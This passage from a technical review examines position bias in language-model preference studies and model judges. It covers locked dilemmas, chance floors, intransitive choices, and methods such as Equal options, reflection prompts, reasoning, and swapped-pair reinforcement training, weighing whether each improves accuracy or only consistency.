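Much of this correlation follows from how the two measures are defined, as Won and colleagues acknowledge. A fully locked dilemma has P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity, so extremity can hardly exceed the share of dilemmas that are not locked. The last column gives this limit, which is approximate because a lock can be partial. If a model answers "B" 20 times in one order and 11 times in the other, the dilemma counts as locked but still adds 0.45 to the sum that is averaged to get extremity. We can therefore learn little about these particular models from the correlation.

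### The chance floor

An indifferent model with no position bias can also appear locked. If each answer is a fair coin toss, 20 answers split 10 to 10 with probability 0.176. "A" is the more common letter with probability (1 − 0.176)/2 = 0.412, and so is "B". The same letter is more common in both orders with probability

0.412² + 0.412² = 0.339

An indifferent model should have about 6 locked dilemmas out of 18 by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 18, far more than that. Claude Opus 4.8 has 11, which is also above chance (p ≈ 0.017). Claude Sonnet 5 has 9, which is not clearly above chance (p ≈ 0.12), so Won and colleagues treat Sonnet as undetermined. The p-value for Opus is not overwhelming evidence, since Opus is one of nine models, but random choice cannot plausibly explain the dilemma in which it answered "B" 40 times.

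With 40 coin tosses per dilemma, the extremity index would average about 0.13, not 0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06, so its answers were more evenly balanced than an indifferent model's would be. The explanation is a lock on "B", which the model answered 95% of the time. A constant 95% rate in both orders would give an extremity of about 0.05.

This could also help interpret a smaller test in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.03 on eight questions of taste, such as choosing a café name. Won and colleagues had no lock count for these questions and could not say whether the model was indifferent or locked. If they again collected 40 answers per question, 0.03 is well below the chance level, which suggests a lock.

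Collecting more answers per dilemma would raise the chance floor for locks toward 50%, because exact ties would become rarer. With 200 answers in each order, the floor would be 45%. Won and colleagues suggest replacing the majority rule with an exact statistical test for each dilemma. For example, a rule that requires the same letter at least 15 times out of 20 in both orders would flag an indifferent model less than 0.1% of the time, though it would miss weaker locks.

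Won and colleagues also split the dilemmas by whether they were locked. Claude Opus 4.8 had an extremity of 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other 7. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 0.09 and 0.87. Sorting coin tosses this way would also produce a gap, with extremities of about 0.06 and 0.16. But the models' gaps are much larger, so each model had a preference on at least some dilemmas.

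### Other access routes and reasoning

The Claude models had answered through Anthropic's subscription command-line client, which adds its own instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had answered through a client that left it little room to reason. Won and colleagues asked the same questions again through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), without reasoning where possible and then with it:

| Model | Measure | Original client | API, no reasoning | API, reasoning enabled |
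|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 18 | – | 4 |

This is stronger evidence than the correlation. If Claude Opus 4.8's score of 0.34 had measured a stable lack of commitment, changing the client should not have nearly doubled it. Won and colleagues conclude only that the low scores did not show neutrality, and do not treat the later scores as the models' true values.

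Reasoning probably explains less of the change than it appears to in the table. For the two Claude models, the entire rise in extremity occurred when the client changed, with reasoning off both before and after. Even with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts. For DeepSeek, the client and the reasoning setting changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

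A separate test also raises doubts about reasoning as a general cure. Claude Opus 5 answered the dilemmas in English at five effort settings. The share of answers with visible reasoning rose from 0% to 22%, but extremity stayed between 0.93 and 0.96, and at most one dilemma was locked at any setting, even without visible reasoning. In Korean at maximum effort, the model reasoned on 68% of the prompts but still had three locked dilemmas.

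The subscription client's instructions probably cause some of the change. When Won and colleagues added a typical set of AI agent instructions to the API prompt, the share of answers for one side of a dilemma moved by an average of 17 percentage points for Opus and 13 for Sonnet. But the added instructions did not reproduce the client's results, and the client's instructions are not public.

Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a single letter in 74 of 720 answers through the API, often because the choice depended on the situation, but it never refused through the subscription client. Won and colleagues left the refusals out, which might exaggerate how committed the model is. Counting every refusal as a neutral answer would lower its API score of 0.66 by at most 0.10, so the score would still have risen from 0.34.

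The study has other limits. The 18 dilemmas are the researchers' own, mostly about work, and do not form a validated scale. The design cannot show whether a model is locked on an option's letter or its position. The results apply only to the specific versions of the models and clients tested. Most of the eight models the researchers retested scored higher on extremity in English than in Korean. The study also does not show how often such locks occur in ordinary use.

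### A five-step check for position lock

Won and colleagues propose the following procedure for any study that measures how firmly a model holds its preferences:

1. Ask about every item in both orders.
2. For each item, check whether the most common letter is the same in both orders.
3. Report the share of locked items next to the extremity score.
4. Do not read a low extremity score as neutrality until the locked share, with its margin of error, has been compared with the chance floor.
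5. If many items are locked, also report extremity for the rest, without treating it as an estimate for the whole set.

The check needs no extra calls if a study already uses both orders and has kept the letters, but the answers must be read correctly. Won and colleagues' first scoring program searched for an "A" or "B" anywhere in a reply, so it recorded a choice even when Claude Haiku 4.5 said it could not reduce the choice to A or B. Haiku had refused or hedged in 26 of 40 replies to that dilemma, and misreading these replies produced a false lock. A different scoring error gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an extremity of 0.11, which rose to 0.80 when the researchers collected its answers again. They found both errors because they had saved the full replies.

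### Disagreements between models

Position lock also distorts comparisons between models. If one model always chooses mercy over consistency and another is locked, their pooled shares differ by 50 points, even though the locked model's choices depend only on position. Two locked models have the same pooled share, so they appear to agree perfectly.

Won and colleagues therefore counted only the dilemmas on which two models favored opposite sides, with both shares at least 10 points away from 50%. A full position lock cannot produce such a disagreement, because it leaves the share at 50%. A partial lock can leave the share further from 50%, but averaging over both orders keeps it on the side of the option the model prefers.

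By this standard, GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 disagreed on 10 of the 18 dilemmas, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-3 on 8. The 36 pairs of models had 136 disagreements in total, and 113 remained when the researchers raised the margin to 16 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed with no other model because it was locked on every dilemma. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 were on opposite sides of 50% on seven dilemmas, but only two of these met the 10-point margin.

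These disagreements are unlikely to come from position bias, but they may not hold for other wordings. When Won and colleagues translated the dilemmas into English, GPT-5.5 changed its choice on 5 of the 18 and GPT-5.4 on 6. So when two models disagree on a single version of a dilemma, part of the reason could be how each responds to that wording.

### Cycles that remain after controlling for order

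Position bias can also make a model look less consistent than it is. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), judges compared the answers of three models at a time, with each pair in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo gave inconsistent preferences, such as X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, in 4% to 8% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 21% to 23%. The researchers concluded that position bias contributed substantially to these inconsistencies but was not the only cause.

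Chawla, Thompson and Young tested for similar inconsistencies in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Seven open models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions. If X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X should beat Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. Choices based on any single set of scores with independent random noise would satisfy this rule.

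In nearly all cases, the models broke the rule more often or more severely than chance would explain. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order to check whether the mix of prompts was responsible. The violations remained significant in all eight. Their average size ranged from negligible for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

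Fixing the order does not rule out position bias, however. Within each combination, the item that came earlier in the researchers' list was always in the same slot, as in the master-list example. Suppose P, Q and R have scores of 1, 2 and 0, the order effect is 2, and the list runs P, Q, R. Then

- P beats Q 73% of the time (log-odds 1 − 2 + 2 = 1)
- Q beats R 98% of the time (log-odds 2 − 0 + 2 = 4)
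- P beats R 95% of the time (log-odds 1 − 0 + 2 = 3)

Under the rule, P should beat R at least 98% of the time. A single set of scores with a constant order effect can therefore break the rule when the order is fixed.

The pooled data are better evidence against this explanation. Averaging over both orders preserves the direction of each preference, so slot effects alone cannot turn one ranking into a full cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman. But the pooled data also combine four wordings, and a model might rank the options differently under each. A cleaner test would keep the wording constant, average the two orders, and count only full cycles.

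Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model may switch between several consistent rankings. In most cases, a statistical model with up to five rankings predicted new choices at least as well as one with a single ranking. A language model that followed two opposite rankings equally often would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time without being locked or indifferent. The five-step check could not distinguish such a model from an indifferent one, because both would appear locked on about a third of the items.

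## Ways to make models less sensitive to order

Averaging a model's answers over both orders corrects for the bias after the model has answered. Other methods change the answers by rewording the prompt, having the model reason first, or training it on swapped pairs. Many of these methods make a model more consistent, but a consistent choice is not necessarily based on the content of the options.

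### Consistency without better judgment

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of texts in both orders, and we know which text in each pair is better. It is right in both orders on 40 pairs, wrong in both on 20, and reverses its choice on the other 40. Each reversal counts as half right, so the judge's average accuracy is 60%. Now suppose that on those last 40 pairs it instead picks whichever text comes first alphabetically. About half of them will become right in both orders and the other half wrong in both, so its average accuracy will stay at about 60%.

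| | Right in both orders | Reversed | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| Reversals settled by the alphabet | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Reversals mostly settled by content | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% |

Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. Here the alphabet rule raises it from 40% to 60%, although the judge is no better at recognizing quality. Average accuracy rises only if more than half of the reversals become consistent choices of the better text, so it is the measure to use when testing whether a method does more than remove reversals.

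### An Equal option and written reflection

Zarei and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on their science summaries, an Equal option and written reflection, using the same four judges and two layouts as before. For written reflection, the judge first read each summary alone with the article and wrote a short paragraph on each of four criteria (factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency). The judge then saw both summaries with both reflections and compared them on each criterion. Both orders used the same reflections, so only the final comparison could depend on the order.

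The table gives the percentage of comparisons on which the judge gave different verdicts in the two orders. This includes reversals and cases where the judge answered "Equal" in only one order.

| Judge | Layout | Neither change | Equal only | Reflection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 73.8 | 44.7 | 61.6 | 36.0 |
| | Summaries first | 82.2 | 61.1 | 63.2 | 36.4 |
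| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 40.3 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 18.2 |
| | Summaries first | 49.9 | 52.8 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 32.8 | 19.1 | 40.9 | 11.4 |
| | Summaries first | 34.1 | 21.8 | 39.2 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 40.3 | 35.6 | 45.1 | 18.1 |
| | Summaries first | 37.5 | 48.0 | 30.9 | 13.0 |

Using the Equal option and reflection together cut disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. When each was used alone, the Equal option raised disagreement in two settings and reflection raised it in three. Zarei and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences may be random.

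The combined method's gains also look larger because they are measured against judging four criteria separately. That made the judges less consistent than a single forced choice about overall preference in seven of the eight settings. Compared with that single choice, the combined method still lowers disagreement in seven settings, by 21% to 66%, but for GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement rises from 28% to 36%.

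### Why an Equal option can backfire

When the judges gave one overall verdict without reflection, adding the Equal option raised disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but on another 26% it answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other.

Suppose a judge at temperature 0 has a positive order effect b and answers "Equal" whenever the log-odds between the options lie between −t and t. In a forced choice, order changes the judge's answer when the value gap d is between −b and b. With the "Equal" option, order changes the answer when d is within b of either t or −t.

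With b = 1 and t = 2, order matters for gaps from 1 to 3 and from −3 to −1. Together, these ranges are twice as wide as the original range from −1 to 1. The judge consistently answers "Equal" for gaps between −1 and 1, so the Equal option reduces disagreement only if enough pairs are that close. With reflection, the judges answered "Equal" in 63% to 74% of calls, which suggests that many pairs were that close.

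Offering "Equal" can also change a judge's other choices, even if the judge rarely picks it. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%. Its first-slot share rose from 76% to 85%, so the new wording strengthened its existing bias toward the first slot.

### When "Equal" is the better answer

Combining reflection with an "Equal" option makes the judges more consistent mostly because they often answer "Equal" instead of picking a winner. They answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same summary in both orders on only 9% to 29%. With reflection but no "Equal" option, they picked the same summary in both orders on 37% to 73%.

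For some criteria, this is probably a better measurement. GPT-5-mini rated the summaries equally fluent in both orders on at least 96% of pairs, which is believable because capable language models wrote all of them. Summaries of the same length can still differ in informativeness, since they can include different facts. The median disagreement across the eight settings was 43% for informativeness and 4% for fluency. The pooled figures therefore look good partly because they include criteria on which the summaries differed little.

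If a judge uses "Equal" for the pairs that order would otherwise have decided, reversals should become rarer among the pairs on which it still picks a winner in both orders. With reflection, reversals became rarer among these pairs in seven of the eight settings. For GPT-OSS-120b with the article first, the rate fell from 41% to 10%.

When the summaries came first, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell only from 63% to 51%, so the winners it still picked were hardly more reliable than coin tosses. Its overall disagreement, however, was much lower than before.

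An Equal option loses information when small differences matter. If a judge answers "Equal" for every gap below some threshold, repeating the question won't reveal a small but real advantage. A preference study could therefore miss weak preferences that sampled forced choices can detect. The option also doesn't help someone who must choose one of two summaries to publish.

The threshold can depend on the model's settings as well as on the texts. In one test per reasoning effort on the same pairs, GPT-OSS-120b answered "Equal" on 12.7% of calls at low effort, 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high. A study should therefore report both the judge's disagreement rate and how often it picks a consistent winner.

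Zarei and colleagues collected no human votes, so their experiment cannot show whether the new verdicts are more accurate. Votes would be most useful on pairs where a judge picked a consistent winner without the Equal option but answered "Equal" when it was available. If people usually agreed with the original winner on these pairs, the option removed real information, but if they split evenly, it removed mostly noise.

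### Prompt templates

Rewording the prompt is a cheaper approach. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, the guide to the pairwiseLLM package, gives results for five templates. Model judges compared all 190 pairs of 20 short writing samples in both orders, with 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The averages below are calculated from the guide's results.

| Main instruction in the template | Average reversal rate | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-4.1 |
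|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a case for each sample, then decide | 11.1% | 11.1% | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| Ignore the order and mentally shuffle the samples | 10.6% | 9.5% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Assess each sample separately, then compare | 10.7% | 12.1% | 19.5% | 8.4% |
| Pick the better sample (short prompt) | 10.7% | 5.8% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| Look for faults in each sample | 13.0% | 20.5% | 20.0% | 8.9% |

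On average, the short prompt did as well as the elaborate ones. It also gave Kimi-K2 its lowest reversal rate and Qwen3-235B its highest, so a template that works well for one judge may work poorly for another. With 190 pairs and a reversal rate of about 10%, the standard error is roughly 2 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences between templates could be due to chance.

All five templates told the judge not to rely on order, so the experiment cannot show whether this warning helps. In 63 of the 75 combinations of template, model and reasoning setting, the judge still favored the second sample. A warning such as "Do not default to the first sample read" might even push a judge toward the second, but testing this would require a template without a warning.

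The experiment also can't show which template produces the most accurate verdicts. The samples have quality scores from 1 to 20, but the guide does not compare the judges' choices with those scores. Only summary figures remain in its archive, so nobody can make the comparison from the published data.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The guide also tested four models with and without extended reasoning. These are their reversal rates, averaged over the five templates:

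| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.1% | 16.1% |

The Claude models ran at temperature 0 without reasoning and at temperature 1 with it. Sampling adds random reversals, so the benefit of reasoning may be slightly larger than the table shows. GPT-5.1, which used a low reasoning setting, reversed its choices more often with reasoning than without. Its first-slot shares imply that nearly all its reversals favored the second sample in both conditions, so the increase looks like stronger position bias rather than added randomness.

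*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found a clearer benefit from reasoning. Judges were more consistent when they reasoned in tests of several biases, including position bias. On a set of difficult chat questions, the gain was 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the bias.

A judge trained to reason can still be sensitive to order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that reversing every pair changed the accuracy of two versions of one such judge, RM-R1-7B, by 11.9 and 9.9 points on the InfoBench benchmark. Reasoning also increased position bias in the economic choices of most of the small models discussed earlier, and it did not remove every position lock in the study by Won and colleagues.

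One reason may be that order affects what a judge detects. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between an original machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. The models often picked the original in one order but not in the other. For these pairs, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked whether the judge's explanation of its correct choice identified the flaw. The more capable judges' explanations did so more than 86% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6's did so 92% of the time despite its marked position bias.

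Most of these correct choices were therefore not lucky guesses. The judge found the flaw in one order but chose the flawed design in the other. Counting such a pair as a tie would discard a correct finding that reading both explanations could recover. Several models also reasoned longer and reported less confidence when the original design came second, which is further evidence that order affects their reasoning as well as their final answer.

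This test is useful because the flaw is planted, so the correct answer is known. A reasoning method that makes a judge more faithful to content should help it find the flaw in both orders. A judge that only learned to repeat its verdict could reverse less often without finding more flaws.

### Training on swapped pairs

Developers can also train a judge to give the same answer in both orders. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. Their method has four steps:

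1. Create pairs with a known better answer. For 17,000 chat prompts, a model altered the user's request and answered the altered version, which gave a worse answer to the original. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result.
2. Put both orders of each pair in the same training batch.
3. Have the judge reason and give a verdict several times for each prompt.
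4. Reward the verdicts, and make those with above-average rewards more likely.

In the basic version, the judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In the stricter version, it earns 1 only if it is right in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues compared judges trained with these two versions against a judge trained on each pair in one random order. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs, and on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. All figures are percentages, and the averages over the two orders are this report's additions.

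| Training | PPE: average accuracy | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: reversed | JudgeBench: average accuracy | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 54.9 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| One random order per pair | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 53.9 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 57.3 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Both orders, reward only if right in both | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.5 | 45.4 | 26.0 |

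On the larger benchmark, adding swapped copies made almost no difference to the reversal rate. This makes sense because random order already prevents the judge from learning that the better answer is usually in one particular slot. Swapped copies seemed to help more on JudgeBench, but those results are less precise because they come from only 350 pairs.

The stricter reward reduced reversals on PPE from 37% to 29% of pairs, but average accuracy did not improve. The share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose by about 5 percentage points, and the share it got wrong in both rose by about 3. This is close to the alphabet example, where the judge becomes more consistent but not more accurate.

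The reward may contribute to this result. Under the basic reward, a judge that reverses its choice when the order changes earns 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so it scores higher than a judge that is wrong in both. Under the stricter reward, both outcomes earn 0, so training does not favor a reversal over two matching wrong answers.

A larger model also remained substantially sensitive to order after training. Llama 3.3 70B, trained with both orders and the basic reward, still reversed its choice on 22% of PPE pairs and 21% of JudgeBench pairs when the order was swapped.

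### Rewarding agreement separately

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, address another problem with training on swapped pairs. GRPO, the standard training method, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. If a judge always answers "A" for a pair, all its answers are right in one order and wrong in the other. Each order is a separate prompt, so every answer earns its prompt's average reward. GRPO therefore neither reinforces nor discourages any answer, and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

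PA-GRPO compares rewards across both orders rather than within each order. Correct answers then score above the average and wrong ones below it, so training pushes the judge toward "A" in one order and away from it in the other. This should especially help judges with a position lock.

PA-GRPO also adds a separate reward for agreement. Leaving aside small adjustments for length and format, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The program matches each answer in one order with an answer in the other, then adds λ to both rewards if they name the same option and subtracts λ if they do not. The average reward per answer is

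- 1 + λ if both answers are right
- −λ if one is right and one is wrong
- −1 + λ if both are wrong

If λ is larger than ½, two matching wrong answers earn more on average than a reversal. Being right in both orders always earns the most, but a judge that can't tell which option is better could still gain by arbitrarily choosing the same one in both orders.

Zheng and colleagues trained three open models with PA-GRPO and report that it reduced order and label bias across seven benchmarks while keeping overall performance high. They measure average accuracy separately from agreement, so readers can tell whether a judge has become more accurate or only more consistent.

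### Scoring each option alone

A judge can also avoid order effects by scoring each text in a separate prompt. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge on the same pairs, rewarding it when it gave the better answer a higher score. The 8-billion-parameter model scored the better answer higher on 53.8% of PPE pairs and gave both answers the same score on 9.4%.

The comparable figure for the pairwise judge with the stricter reward was much lower, at 43.9%. However, if each tie counts as half a correct answer, the scoring judge's accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average of 58.3%. Separate scoring removed the order effect and left fewer pairs undecided, but it was hardly more accurate than averaging the pairwise judge's verdicts over both orders.

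Two texts may receive the same score even when a direct comparison would reveal a difference. Averaging scores over several runs reduced ties in Whitehouse and colleagues' tests. Taking the majority verdict over several runs also raised the pairwise judges' consistent accuracy, presumably by removing some random reversals.

### Applying these methods to a model's own preferences

Training is riskier when the aim is to measure what a model prefers. Preference questions have no correct answers, and rewarding any consistent answer could teach the model a preference it didn't have.

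Training can create preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model toward preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched those levels. Researchers who train a model to choose consistently and then measure its preferences might therefore be measuring the result of their own training.

PINE, which makes the computation independent of order, avoids this problem because it requires no training. But it still changes how the model processes the options, so the model's choices with PINE need checking too. Prompts that ask for reflection can also change what the model prefers, for example by drawing attention to a feature it would otherwise have given little weight.

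Researchers could test for this by estimating the value gap of each pair before they apply a method. The method should settle most reversals in favor of the option that already had the higher value. If it favors the lower-valued option about as often, it has made the model more consistent without revealing its original preference. The choices should still respond to changes in content. For example, a model that now always takes the car over $3,000 should switch to the money when the sum becomes large enough.
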